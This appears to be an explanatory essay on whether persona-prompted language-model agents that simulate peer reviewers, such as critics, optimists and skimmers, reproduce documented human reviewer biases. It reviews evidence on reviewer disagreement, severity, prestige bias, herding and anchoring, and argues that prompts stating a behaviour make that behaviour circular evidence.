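# Persona prompting of language-model agents: do assigned archetypes such as critic, optimist and skimmer reproduce real human biases?

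## What a persona prompt is and why reviewers are simulated

Persona prompting means giving a language model a written description of a person or type of person and having it respond as that person would. Product designers and marketers have built personas, or profiles of typical customers, since the 2000s, at first from surveys and interviews, as Batzner, Stocker and colleagues recount in *Whose Personae?* (2025). Language models made it possible to question these profiles. Social scientists now use persona prompts to simulate survey respondents, and some computer scientists use them to simulate peer reviewers, the researchers who judge one another's papers before publication.

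Simulated reviewers are often stock types, such as a harsh critic, an optimist or a reviewer who only skims. The simulated critic may mark a paper down only because the prompt told it to be harsh, so its score is not necessarily evidence of how harsh human critics judge papers.

### The model, the prompt and the agent

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. This training lets it play characters, since continuing a pirate's speech means predicting what a pirate might say. A second stage, post-training, then fits the model to one character, which *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes as the "AI Assistant", helpful, honest and harmless. This is the character most people meet when they open a chatbot.

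A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. The system prompt is the part a developer or researcher places before the conversation, and it applies to everything that follows. A *persona prompt* is text, usually in the system prompt, that describes the kind of person the model should be or how such a person behaves. It can be as short as "You are a conservative person" or "Speak like Muhammad Ali", which come from two of the 63 studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed. Other personas are written in the first person, as a user might introduce herself, or built from chat logs or a row of survey answers. This text does not alter the model itself, and the critic and the optimist in a simulation are often the same model given different descriptions.

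An *agent* is a language model inside software that lets it act over several steps. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists planning, outside tools and memory as the usual additions to the model. Simulated reviewers tend to be simpler. The software gives the agent a paper, collects its review, shows it the other reviews and prompts it to revise. If the agent has memory, it can be just a short summary of earlier rounds added to the start of the next prompt.

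To find out what a persona contributes, a researcher needs a *no-persona baseline*, which is the same model doing the same task with no persona in the prompt. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated stories, compares a character's action at every decision with what the model produces without the persona. Even without a persona, though, the model still plays its default character, the Assistant, which has habits of its own. Lu and colleagues compared the internal activity of three models playing 275 different roles. In one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, "reviewer" was close to the default Assistant, while "procrastinator" and "fool" were among the roles least like it. A careless reviewer may therefore be further from a model's default behavior than a careful one.

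### Kinds of persona

Researchers use the word "persona" loosely. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to mean a description of a person, covering whichever traits a study needs to control. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it more strictly, as a set of characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across everything one speaker writes. Under this definition, someone can write stiffly at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, because persona and situation together predict the behaviour. A description is quick to write, but researchers have to test whether a model given one shows characteristics that persist and predict its behaviour.

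Persona prompts also differ in what they describe. An occupational role is a job or career stage, as when *PeerCheck* (2026) had models review papers as professors, PhD students, undergraduates and industry experts. A personality trait is a disposition, sometimes given as a level on a psychologist's scale ("Openness: Extremely High"). A demographic profile lists facts such as age, country and education. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes how researchers use such facts to build "digital twins" of survey respondents and collect the twins' answers in place of the respondents' own. An *archetype* is a persona defined by a recognisable way of behaving, such as the critic or the skimmer.

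Actual prompts mix these kinds freely, and other authors classify them differently. Chen and colleagues include occupations and personality types in "demographic persona", along with gender and ethnicity, and have separate classes for famous characters and for individuals whose own data are given to the model. The finer division is useful for studying human bias because the kinds differ in how much of the behaviour they specify. "You are a 58-year-old professor" leaves the model to supply the behaviour, while "You are a harsh critic" specifies it but omits nearly everything else about the person.

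Archetypes need sorting too. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System*, a simulation that gives reviewers chess-style ratings, use six of them:

| What the archetype varies | Archetype | Conduct described |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | Critic | Strict standards, a focus on flaws, scepticism by default |
| Stance | Optimist | A focus on strengths, positive ratings most of the time |
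| Effort | Skimmer | Superficial work and little engagement with the paper |
| Knowledge | Expert | Careful professional assessment with full engagement |
| Knowledge | Bluffer | An authoritative tone resting on a partial reading |
| Social style | Harmonizer | Consensus-seeking, with few extreme judgements |

The left-hand column is a simplification. The bluffer persona varies effort as well as knowledge, because it reads only part of the paper, and the expert is diligent as well as skilled. If the expert and the skimmer disagree about a paper, nobody can tell which difference between them caused the disagreement. *AgentReview* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier simulation, partly avoids this problem by using opposed pairs (responsible and irresponsible, benign and malicious, knowledgeable and unknowledgeable) that can be varied one at a time.

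### How a conference reviews papers

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which review thousands of papers in a fixed season. Several of the simulations use papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose review procedure is fairly typical.

Authors submit their papers. Reviewers then bid by marking the submissions they would like to review, and the organisers assign papers taking into account bids, expertise and conflicts of interest. In the 2026 round, reviewers had about three weeks to read and write. In its reviewer guide, ICLR asks them to summarise what the paper claims, list its strong and weak points, make a recommendation with reasons, and write questions for the authors. They also give a numerical score. Reviewers work independently at this stage.

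The authors then see the reviews and answer them in a rebuttal. At ICLR they may also revise the paper. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, limits this exchange to three rounds (rebuttal, reviewer's follow-up, authors' follow-up) of 5,000 characters each. Reviewers read one another's comments, discuss the paper and may change their scores. The area chair, a senior reviewer, weighs the reviews rather than just averaging the scores, and recommends acceptance or rejection. ICML expects its area chairs to know the field well enough to judge a submission's contribution against earlier work. At ICLR, area chairs can also call a meeting about borderline papers.

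In its retrospective on the 2026 round, ICLR (2026) reported 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, a little over four each, and an acceptance rate of 27.4%. Bias can enter at several stages of the review process. Severity shows in the first scores, before reviewers have talked to each other, while deference to colleagues can only show in the discussion. A simulation that omits a stage will therefore miss any bias that arises there.

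### Why researchers simulate it

Many AI systems for peer review write reviews. A 2026 survey, *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, distinguishes these from systems that simulate the review process in order to study it. Jin and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both give reviewers' hidden motives as a reason to simulate. A low score may reflect high standards, haste, rivalry or a bad paper, and the review seldom shows which, but in a simulation the researcher knows the motive because they wrote it.

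Both groups also point to privacy, though this concern applies only partly to ICLR. Its reviews are public on the website OpenReview, but the conference withholds the reviewers' names, so an outsider cannot easily follow one reviewer from paper to paper. A leak during the 2026 discussion period showed why the names are kept secret. Someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview's software and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed at once. ICLR froze the discussion, restored every score to its pre-rebuttal value and reassigned the area chairs.

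The strongest reason, to my mind the only one that simulation answers in full, is missing here: experiment.

ment at real conferences is rare. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has had separate sets of reviewers judge the same submissions, but no organiser is likely to hand a real paper to a reviewer with orders to be careless. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CABAL*, study collusion, where reviewers secretly agree to bid for one another's papers and favour them. Nobody can rerun a conference with the same papers and the same people while changing only whether some of them collude. In a simulation it is easy. Zhou and colleagues took 140 reviewer profiles from real researchers' public records, generated 100 synthetic papers, and paired each collusive run with an honest one. Every persona has a fixed layer, with the reviewer's expertise and the scoring rules, and a second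 layer that makes the reviewer honest or collusive.

The design is suited to studying how collusion, once present, affects the assignment of papers. It could not show how many human reviewers collude, because the researchers set that number themselves.

### Three uses that need different evidence

Some people use personas to get varied feedback. The survey of AI reviewing describes MARG, a system in which separate agents criticise a paper's experiments, clarity and impact. This use of personas succeeds if authors find the comments correct and useful and the agents notice different things, even if no human reviewer ever thought that way.

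Other researchers simulate reviewers to get better judgements. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) combine simulated reviewers with different personas and check their verdicts against the conference's own decisions. The aim is accuracy, which a panel could achieve even if its reviewers behaved quite unlike humans.

Learning about people is harder because a claim about how careless reviewers behave needs some human data. A no-persona baseline shows only how the persona text changed the model's behavior. Jin and colleagues rely on such a baseline and acknowledge that they did not directly compare their simulated outcomes with real ones.

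Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, examine ways to combine simulations with human data. One is to check that the model matches people in one setting and then trust it in a related one. Hullman and colleagues consider this unfit for confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, because a match in the first setting cannot rule out systematic error in the second. Another is to run the simulation first and use it to choose which hypotheses to test with people. A third is statistical calibration, in which researchers collect human answers for a small sample and model answers for a much larger one, measure the discrepancy where the two overlap, and adjust the estimate for it. Calibration gives valid estimates if its assumptions hold, though a poor model adds little precision. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research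 Method* (2025) is more hopeful about simulation in general, but it too recommends the models of its day for pilot and exploratory studies, leaving complete studies until there is further progress.

Archetypes are hard to calibrate because a researcher would need, for a simulated skimmer, reviews by people known to have skimmed. Skimming is hidden behaviour, and the simulation was supposed to get around that problem. Studies can also leave unclear which people a persona represents. Batzner and colleagues found that 43% of the studies they reviewed targeted an undifferentiated "general population", and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative.

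### What one skimmed review could show

Consider an invented persona prompt:

> You review papers for a machine-learning conference. You are busy, and this paper does not interest you. You look at the abstract and the figures, glance over the rest, and write your review in a few minutes.

Suppose the model returns a four-sentence review: the topic is timely, the experiments look limited, more comparisons would help, and the score is 5 out of 10. What has the researcher learned?

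A short, vague review from a skimmer persona shows at least that this model can produce such a review under this wording. If the no-persona baseline gives the same paper a long review and a score of 7, and the difference survives repeated runs, then the persona text caused the difference on this paper. This does not show that the model read less, because the software supplied the whole paper and nothing in the prompt enforces a partial reading. The researcher also cannot assume that a review is poor because the persona was a poor reviewer, since a model may resist the instruction and write a sound review anyway. For this reason, *TADDLE* (2026), which generates reviews from six deliberately deficient personas, has humans label each review from its text.

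The skimmer's brevity is weak evidence about human skimmers, because the prompt strongly implied that the review should be short. The score is more interesting because the prompt did not mention it. If the skimmer consistently scored papers two points below the baseline, that would be an effect nobody wrote into the prompt. It might come from real hurried reviews in the training text, but it might equally come from a common belief about careless reviewers or from the prompt's bored tone. Choosing between these explanations requires a record of how hurried human reviewers behave.

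## What is documented about human reviewers

Researchers know a good deal about how often peer reviewers disagree and something about a few specific biases, but much less about individual reviewers. To support claims about critics or skimmers, they need records of the same person judging many papers, which anonymous reviewing makes hard to get.

### How often reviewers disagree

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS sent a random tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. This estimate is based on about forty accepted papers per committee, and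 Cortes and Lawrence give a plausible range of 38% to 64%.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the two committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%, compared with 35.1% for random decisions at the same acceptance rate. (Without the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, the figure is 26.6%.) Each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. Disagreement fell to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted close calls, which area chairs had marked as decisions that could go the other way, as agreement. On 24 papers, however, the committees reached opposite verdicts, each unanimously.

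Two simulated panels that always agreed would therefore be unlike NeurIPS, even if their verdicts were sensible. But disagreement alone is not bias. One reviewer might give a paper a 4 and another a 7 because the first is strict with everybody, which is a severity offset, or because the two disagree about this paper.

### How large severity offsets are

Cortes and Lawrence separated these possibilities with a model that the 2014 chairs had used to calibrate scores. It treats each score as a sum:

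*score = paper quality + reviewer offset + subjective remainder*

Paper quality is the part of the score that all the paper's reviewers share. The offset belongs to one reviewer and is the same for every paper that person judges. The remainder is one reviewer's opinion of one paper. Cortes and Lawrence fitted the model to about 6,000 scores from 1,474 reviewers on a ten-point scale. The variances, which measure how widely each part is spread, were 1.28 for paper quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for the remainder.

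The offset has a variance of 0.24, so its standard deviation is about half a point. If offsets follow a bell curve, as assumed in the model, about two thirds of reviewers were within half a point of average severity, and only about one in fifty was more than a full point harsher. A critic persona that took two points off every paper would be about four standard deviations harsher than the average reviewer. Reviewers at NeurIPS disagreed mostly because they had different opinions of particular papers, and only a little because some were harsher in general.

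The model probably overstates how much reviewers share. It predicts a correlation of 0.50 between the scores of two single reviewers, so averages over three independent reviewers should correlate at about 0.75. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55, which means they agreed less than the model predicts. Cortes and Lawrence compare the 0.55 with the 0.50 predicted for single reviewers.

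Feilian Huang (2026) ran into a similar problem in *The Review Lottery*, which analyzed 134,912 public reviews from ICLR 2017–2025. Paper quality accounted for 38% to 58% of the variance in scores, depending on the year. Simulated committees of four disagreed on 21.9% of papers, compared with 26.6% for the 2021 NeurIPS committees. One likely reason is that the public scores date from after the discussion, when reviewers agree more, and the model's estimate of paper quality includes this extra agreement. Huang could not estimate reviewer offsets because the data do not link one reviewer's scores across papers.

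Signed reviews make it easier to see which reviewers are consistently harsh or lenient. On H1 Connect, a website where invited experts recommend published biomedical papers, every rating carries the expert's name. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analysed 239,521 ratings by 12,649 experts and found that differences in the experts' severity explained more of the variation in ratings than differences between the papers did.

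| Ratings | Share due to the paper | Share due to reviewer severity | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 (Cortes and Lawrence) | 45.9% | 8.6% | 45.5% |
| ICLR 2017–2025 (Feilian Huang) | 38–58% | Not separable from the remainder | 42–62% |
| H1 Connect (Ward and colleagues) | 18% | 26% | 56% |

The H1 Connect figures probably overstate how much severity would affect ratings at a conference. The experts choose which papers to rate, all the papers have already passed peer review, and the scale runs only from "Good" to "Exceptional", so the papers differ less than conference submissions do. Most papers also had only one rating, which makes it hard to separate the paper's effect on the rating from the judge's. When Ward and colleagues kept only papers with at least two judges, and judges with at least two papers, the share due to severity fell.

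Whether a reviewer's offset lasts is harder to establish. NeurIPS reviewers judged about four papers each in one season, and the model treats their offsets as fixed. A radiology journal kept a longer record, covering 660 referees who each received at least ten manuscripts between 1985 and 1990. On its scale from 1 (accept) to 9 (reject), the referees' averages formed a bell curve around 4.8, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The twelve harshest referees gave an average of 6.9 to papers that more typical referees rated 5.1, so worse papers alone do not explain their harsh ratings.

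Some of that gap was chance, since the journal chose the twelve for their extreme averages. The spread of averages also narrowed to 0.6 among referees with fifty or more reviews, as it would if chance had widened it among those with fewer. The remaining spread is decent evidence that some referees are persistently strict or lenient at one journal. The journal did not compare the referees' early ratings with their later ones or follow the referees to other journals.

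### Differences that a single offset misses

Reviewers also value different things. Experts on H1 Connect can tag a paper with attributes such as "New Finding" or "Technical Advance". When Ward and colleagues modeled how much each expert's ratings depended on such attributes, differences in weighting explained 49.5% of the variance, while general severity explained only 11.5%. However, the experts tagged the same papers they rated, so some of this may reflect different tagging habits.

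ICLR reviewers score papers on separate criteria as well as overall. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) compares each overall score with the one that the reviewer's own criterion scores would produce under the community's typical weighting. The median gap was about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. In a simplified process that accepts the papers with the highest average scores, removing these gaps would change 16% of decisions. A simulated critic that lowers every score by the same amount would not reproduce this variation, and two such critics would agree far more often than human reviewers do.

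Reviewers in different fields may also use the scale differently. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared ICLR papers on different topics with the same average score. In 2026, acceptance rates for papers scoring near 5 typically differed by about six percentage points between two topics. It is unclear from the data whether reviewers in some fields are stricter or area chairs know something that the scores omit. Either way, a reviewer who seems harsh compared with the whole conference may be ordinary within a field, so a severity offset has to come from comparison with other reviewers of the same papers.

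Severity is also separate from discrimination, the ability to tell stronger papers from weaker ones. A reviewer who takes a point off every score still ranks the papers in the same order. Discrimination is hard to measure in human reviewers because there is no agreed list of good papers. Cortes and Lawrence used citations over the following seven years as a rough substitute. Reviewers' scores had no detectable correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05), but the correlation was 0.22 among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. If citations are a fair measure, reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones.

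### Prestige and resubmission

Reviewers differ in how harshly they score. Other biases push many reviewers in the same direction, and experimenters can test for these by changing one fact about a paper and keeping the rest the same.

The best-known reviewer bias concerns the author's reputation. Reviewers see authors' names in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. The 2017 conference on Web Search and Data Mining (WSDM) assigned every paper two single-blind and two double-blind reviewers. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) found that seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. A multiplier of 1.63 would raise a 50% chance of a positive review to about 62%.

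The two groups of reviewers bid separately for papers, and those who could see the names favored papers from top institutions in their bids, so some of the difference in scores may come from who reviewed which papers. The experiment also stopped before reviewers discussed the papers, so it cannot show whether discussion would have weakened the effect.

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) varied which author's name, if any, reviewers saw on a manuscript by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known former student of his. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

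The name on the invitation also affected whether researchers agreed to review. According to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the experiment, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith and 28.5% when it named Inoua. To keep this from distorting the verdicts, Huber and colleagues randomly assigned one of the three versions of the paper to people who had accepted an invitation that named no author, which makes the comparison unusually clean. However, the experiment used only one paper, and the gap in fame between Smith and Inoua was about as wide as an experimenter could arrange.

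Other results are weaker or more mixed. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment by the economist Rebecca Blank, who randomly assigned 1,498 journal submissions to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors from mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers could see their names, but those at the top and bottom showed no significant difference. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* reports the finding stated in its title. On H1 Connect, gender and the authors' part of the world explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. A simulated reviewer should probably favour famous authors to some degree, but the evidence on human reviewers does not establish a single figure for how much.

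Reviewers can also score a paper lower when they know it was previously rejected. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), by Stelmakh and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in which 133 novice reviewers, mostly master's and junior PhD students, reviewed 19 papers. Reviewers who were told that the paper they were reviewing had been rejected elsewhere scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than those who were not told (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30).

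A shift of that size in one review can affect whether a paper is accepted. At ICML 2012, papers with an average score of 2.67 on a four-point scale were six times as likely to be accepted as papers with 2.33. With three reviewers, that gap is one point from one reviewer. The trial does not show that experienced reviewers share the bias, and its participants may not represent even the novice reviewers at large conferences.

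### Do reviewers follow one another?

When reviewers discuss a paper, they may herd, following whoever speaks first. ICML tested this in 2020 on 1,544 papers whose reviewers had disagreed. The organisers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for 755 papers and the most negative reviewer for the other 789. They then invited the reviewer from the opposite extreme to join in, so that both would take part in either case and only their speaking order would differ.

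The requests worked well enough for a fair test. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, report that the reviewers who opened the discussion had given the paper an average of 4.03 out of 6 in the positive group and 2.76 in the negative group. Herding should have raised acceptances in the positive group, but the conference accepted 21% of the papers there and 25% in the negative group, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .122). The confidence interval for the positive group's acceptance rate runs from eight points below the negative group's to one point above it, so any herding of the expected kind was probably small.

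The scores within each paper nevertheless converged. Their standard deviation began near 1.1 and fell by about 0.22 in both groups, while the average score barely changed.

Convergence is easy to confuse with herding, in which the final scores depend on who opened the discussion. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 2, 4 and 6, then change their scores to 3, 4 and 5 after discussion. They have converged, but the average is still 4, so the paper's chances are much the same. Under herding, the scores might settle around 5 if the reviewer who gave the 6 spoke first, and around 3 if the reviewer who gave the 2 did. At ICML, the reviewers who opened the discussion moved towards the others, and the others moved enough in the opposite direction to cancel this out.

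The trial compared only discussions opened by the reviewers with the highest and lowest scores, so an opener with a middling score, or a famous reviewer, might have had more effect. It also could not show why scores converged, because reviewers had read both the authors' rebuttal and each other's comments and might have been responding to either.

Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) isolated the influence of other reviewers in a field experiment on biomedical research proposals. After experts had scored a proposal, the experimenters showed them made-up scores attributed to other reviewers. The experts changed their own scores in 47% of cases. Because the invented scores contained no information about the proposal, this is good evidence that experts change their scores in response to one another's opinions. The finding is compatible with the ICML result, because people can give weight to their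 colleagues' views without giving extra weight to the first one they hear.

Agreement reached through discussion may not make decisions more reliable. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofer and colleagues (2000) on reviews of medical care, in which discussion brought the two members of a pair closer together but did not bring different pairs closer to each other. The NeurIPS 2021 results look similar, as the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. A simulation should reproduce both effects, with discussion bringing reviewers on the same panel closer together but leaving separate panels about as far apart as before.

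### Do reviewers cling to their first scores?

Authors often complain that reviewers ignore rebuttals. One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from an initial value and adjust too little when new information arrives. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested for this in 108 researchers from computer science and related fields, using a fake paper with an animated chart (*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, 2023).

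The control group saw the animated chart play through to a strong result. The experimental group saw it frozen on an early frame, where the proposed method barely beat the baseline. After these reviewers had submitted their scores, the experimenters blamed a technical fault, showed them the working animation and let them revise. Without that explanation, reviewers might have marked the authors down for making a mistake, which would have looked like anchoring.

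The effect size A is the chance that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the experimental group, with ties split evenly, so 0.50 means no difference. The frozen chart lowered the initial marks for the paper's evaluation (A = 0.64, p = 0.0096) and perhaps the overall scores (A = 0.59, p = 0.058). After revision, the overall scores matched the control group's (A = 0.50, p = 0.61), which suggests that reviewers who had started too low caught up completely.

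This is weaker evidence than the ICML trial. The frozen chart changed overall scores only modestly, which left little room to observe anchoring, and 108 people may be too few to detect a small bias. Reviewers may also find it easier to change their minds about a broken animation than about an argument they have put in writing. Still, this trial does not support simulating a reviewer whose assessment stays the same after an error is corrected.

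### What reviewers leave undone

Conference organisers cannot watch reviewers read papers, so they have to infer effort from signs such as a missing or short review, an overlooked error, or silence in the discussion.

Reviewers seem to rarely neglect an assignment entirely. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020) reports that fewer than 5% of assignments in the main reviewer pool at ICML 2020 never produced a review. Light participation is much more common. At NeurIPS 2016, reviewers posted in the discussion for only 30% of their assigned papers.

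The closest evidence on hurried reviewing comes from NeurIPS 2014, where Cortes and Lawrence compared reviews submitted before and after the deadline. Late reviews were shorter, gave higher scores, and were less confident by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. If lateness is a sign of haste, hurried reviewers were slightly generous, and a skimmer persona that marks papers down would have the bias backwards. But lateness is a crude sign of haste because some late reviewers had only received the paper late, and the comparison was not randomised.

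Missed problems are harder to interpret. *Pride and prejudice* (Le Sueur, Dagliati and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment at the medical journal BMJ in which researchers planted eight errors in a 600-word paper and sent it to 300 reviewers. The typical reviewer found two errors, and a fifth found none. Some reviewers may have skimmed. Others may have read carefully but lacked the knowledge to spot the errors, or stopped looking after finding one serious flaw.

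Even conscientious reviews are incomplete. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, broke the reviews from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment into separate claims. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a large pool of reviewers would eventually raise. In 81% of cases, only one reviewer mentioned the issue. The reviewed papers clearly refuted 18.2% of the concrete criticisms, though a language model judged this from the final versions, which authors may have corrected after the reviews.

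Given these figures, a simulated skimmer is hard to recognise from its output, because a review that misses most of a paper's problems and gets one of them wrong is quite ordinary even from a human who made an effort.

### Are critics, optimists and skimmers real types?

Modellers were inventing reviewer types long before they had language models. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes programs with "altruist" reviewers who accept everything, "misanthropists" who reject everything and "selfish" ones who reject work better than their own. Modellers assume these types to explore what would happen if such people existed. Neither the simulations nor academic jokes about "Reviewer 2", the hostile referee, are evidence that they do.

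Finding types in data is harder, because many methods will divide any group of people, even one without distinct types. *Anomalies in the peer-review system* (2016) sorted more than 2,300 referees of a physics journal into two groups using seven features of their records. The 339 referees in the smaller group accepted papers that later received fewer citations than those the other referees accepted, and rejected papers that later received more. This is evidence that they were worse at telling stronger papers from weaker ones, but the researchers set the algorithm to find two groups, so the division partly reflects that choice.

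Le Sueur and colleagues let the data choose the number. They rated 596 reports from ten biomedical journals that publish their reviews, and 46 anonymous reports supplied by colleagues, on qualities such as harshness, detail and positiveness. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for hidden groups behind a set of observed traits, and tested solutions with one to ten groups. Three fitted best:

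| Name given to the group | Share | Typical report |
|---|---|---|
| Nurturing | 22.3% | Long, detailed, positive and constructive |
| Begrudged | 33.4% | Harsh, short and not very constructive |
| Blasé | 44.3% | Quick, short and generally positive, with little constructive advice |

The combinations do not fit the usual archetypes well. The harsh reports were short and thin, unlike what would be expected from a critic who studies a paper closely and applies strict standards. The blasé reports come closest to skimming and were mostly favourable, so an optimist persona and a skimmer persona might both match the same reports.

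Le Sueur and colleagues describe types of reviewer, but they classified individual reports, and the same person might write a nurturing report one time and a blasé one the next. All the papers were eventually accepted, so the sample leaves out many of the reports in which a harsh critic would be most visible. The researchers also agreed only moderately when they rated the same report for harshness. The editor of the radiology journal, by contrast, found that the strictest and the most lenient referees both tended to write long, careful reports, but the journal had already dropped extreme referees whose reports were not outstanding.

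None of the three archetypes is an established type of human reviewer. "Critic" and "optimist" are convenient names for the two ends of a continuous range of severity. Researchers have measured that range but have not shown that the people at either end share the rest of the persona, such as a focus on flaws or a sceptical temperament. There is less evidence for "skimmer". Some reviewers do careless work, but the evidence comes from single reports, late reviews and missed errors, so it does not show whether carelessness is a lasting habit of certain people or something that most reviewers do when they are busy.

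## Reproducing a bias and obeying a description

A simulated critic that gives low scores shows *compliance*, meaning that it does what its prompt told it to do. Low scores alone cannot establish *fidelity*, which means that the agent's behaviour matches the recorded behaviour of the people it represents.

### Five tests of reproduction

Whether a simulation reproduces a bias depends on how much of the bias has to match. The table below lists tests roughly from lenient to strict, and the right-hand column applies them to a simulated critic, using evidence about human reviewers.

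| Test | What has to match | What the human record suggests for a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The bias points the same way as in people | Lower scores than other reviewers give the same papers |
| Size | The bias is about as strong as in people | About half a point for a fairly strict NeurIPS reviewer, and more than a full point for only one in fifty |
| Spread | Simulated individuals differ as much as people do | Critics who disagree about which papers are bad |
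| Conditions | The bias appears and vanishes where it does in people | Scores that recover once authors correct a mistaken impression |
| Consequences | Behaviour that the prompt never mentions matches too | Unsettled: harsh biomedical reports were short, but a radiology journal's strictest referees wrote long ones |

A critic persona passes the direction test almost automatically, because a model that follows the persona text will score papers lower than its baseline does. Models sometimes fail to follow a persona, so a pass is not certain, but a researcher learns little from one.

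The size of a bias is more informative, provided the prompt does not specify it. "Be harsh" does not specify how many points to deduct, so a critic that averaged half a point below the other reviewers would be a real match. But if the researcher wrote "score half a point lower than you otherwise would", the agent would pass the size test by following the instruction. Every test in the table measures fidelity only when the prompt does not specify the result.

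Matching the direction of human effects is a weak test of whether a model reproduces a bias, even when the model has no persona to follow. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison of models with people on 156 published experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A model that produces an effect nearly everywhere will match most of the effects that people show. The models' effect sizes correlated with the human ones but were too large.

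Matching human outcomes also doesn't show how the agent reached them. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026), a study of simulated product tests, points out that two people can give the same rating for reasons that call for different remedies. It found that models gave fluent and plausible reasons that did not match those of human participants. A reviewer's low score is similarly ambiguous because it could come from excessive strictness or from haste, which a conference would deal with in different ways.

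### The circularity argument

The main objection to archetype personas is that they return what the researcher put in. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The persona text states the behaviour that the researcher will measure.
2. Models follow such text whether or not real people of that kind behave that way.
3. The behaviour will therefore appear in the simulation whether or not it occurs in people.
4. A result that would appear either way is no evidence about people.

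Suppose a researcher wants to know whether hurried reviewers mark papers down, and gives an agent a persona who is "rushed and hard to please". The agent marks papers down, unlike the late reviewers at NeurIPS 2014. The researcher could not detect this mismatch from the agent's scores alone, because the prompt would produce the same scores whether real hurried reviewers were generous or severe.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, expresses the last step exactly:

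*odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)*

When the prompt guarantees the result, both chances are close to 1, so their ratio is also close to 1 and the odds barely change.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, found that 50.6% of the prompts imposed constraints that predetermined the outcome. In one case, researchers studying how beliefs converge as fake news spreads had told their agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias".

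There is good evidence for the second premise as well. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested reciprocity by having another agent either do the tested agent a favour or not before making a burdensome request. A persona that "values group harmony highly" agreed every time, while one "comfortable disagreeing with others" almost never agreed. The favour, which the experiment was designed to test, made no difference to either persona because the persona sentence determined the answer. Models sometimes ignore their prompts, but those exceptions are evidence only about the model and not about human reviewers.

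I think the argument is sound for any behaviour that the prompt states, but it does not apply to other behaviour. *The PIMMUR Principles* gives the example of a game in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Making most agents highly selfish would spoil a study of how people in general play, but it is legitimate if the question is how selfish people play. Likewise, a researcher may stipulate that a reviewer is harsh and then study what else happens.

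### What unstated consequences can show

The best reply to the circularity argument is that it applies only to behaviour the prompt states, and a simulated conference produces far more behaviour than a short persona prompt describes. Some of that behaviour follows from the rules of the simulation. In the collusion study by Zhou and colleagues, for example, the bids and the assignment procedure determine who reviews which paper. If the procedure is realistic, a finding about assignments can be sound even though the researchers scripted the collusion.

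Other consequences depend on what the model has learned about people. If a critic persona writes shorter reviews or concedes less in discussion, the model inferred that behaviour from the description, since no rule of the conference produced it. Such an inference is informative about people only if the prompt did not address the behaviour, the model's associations reflect how humans behave, and someone has human data to check them against.

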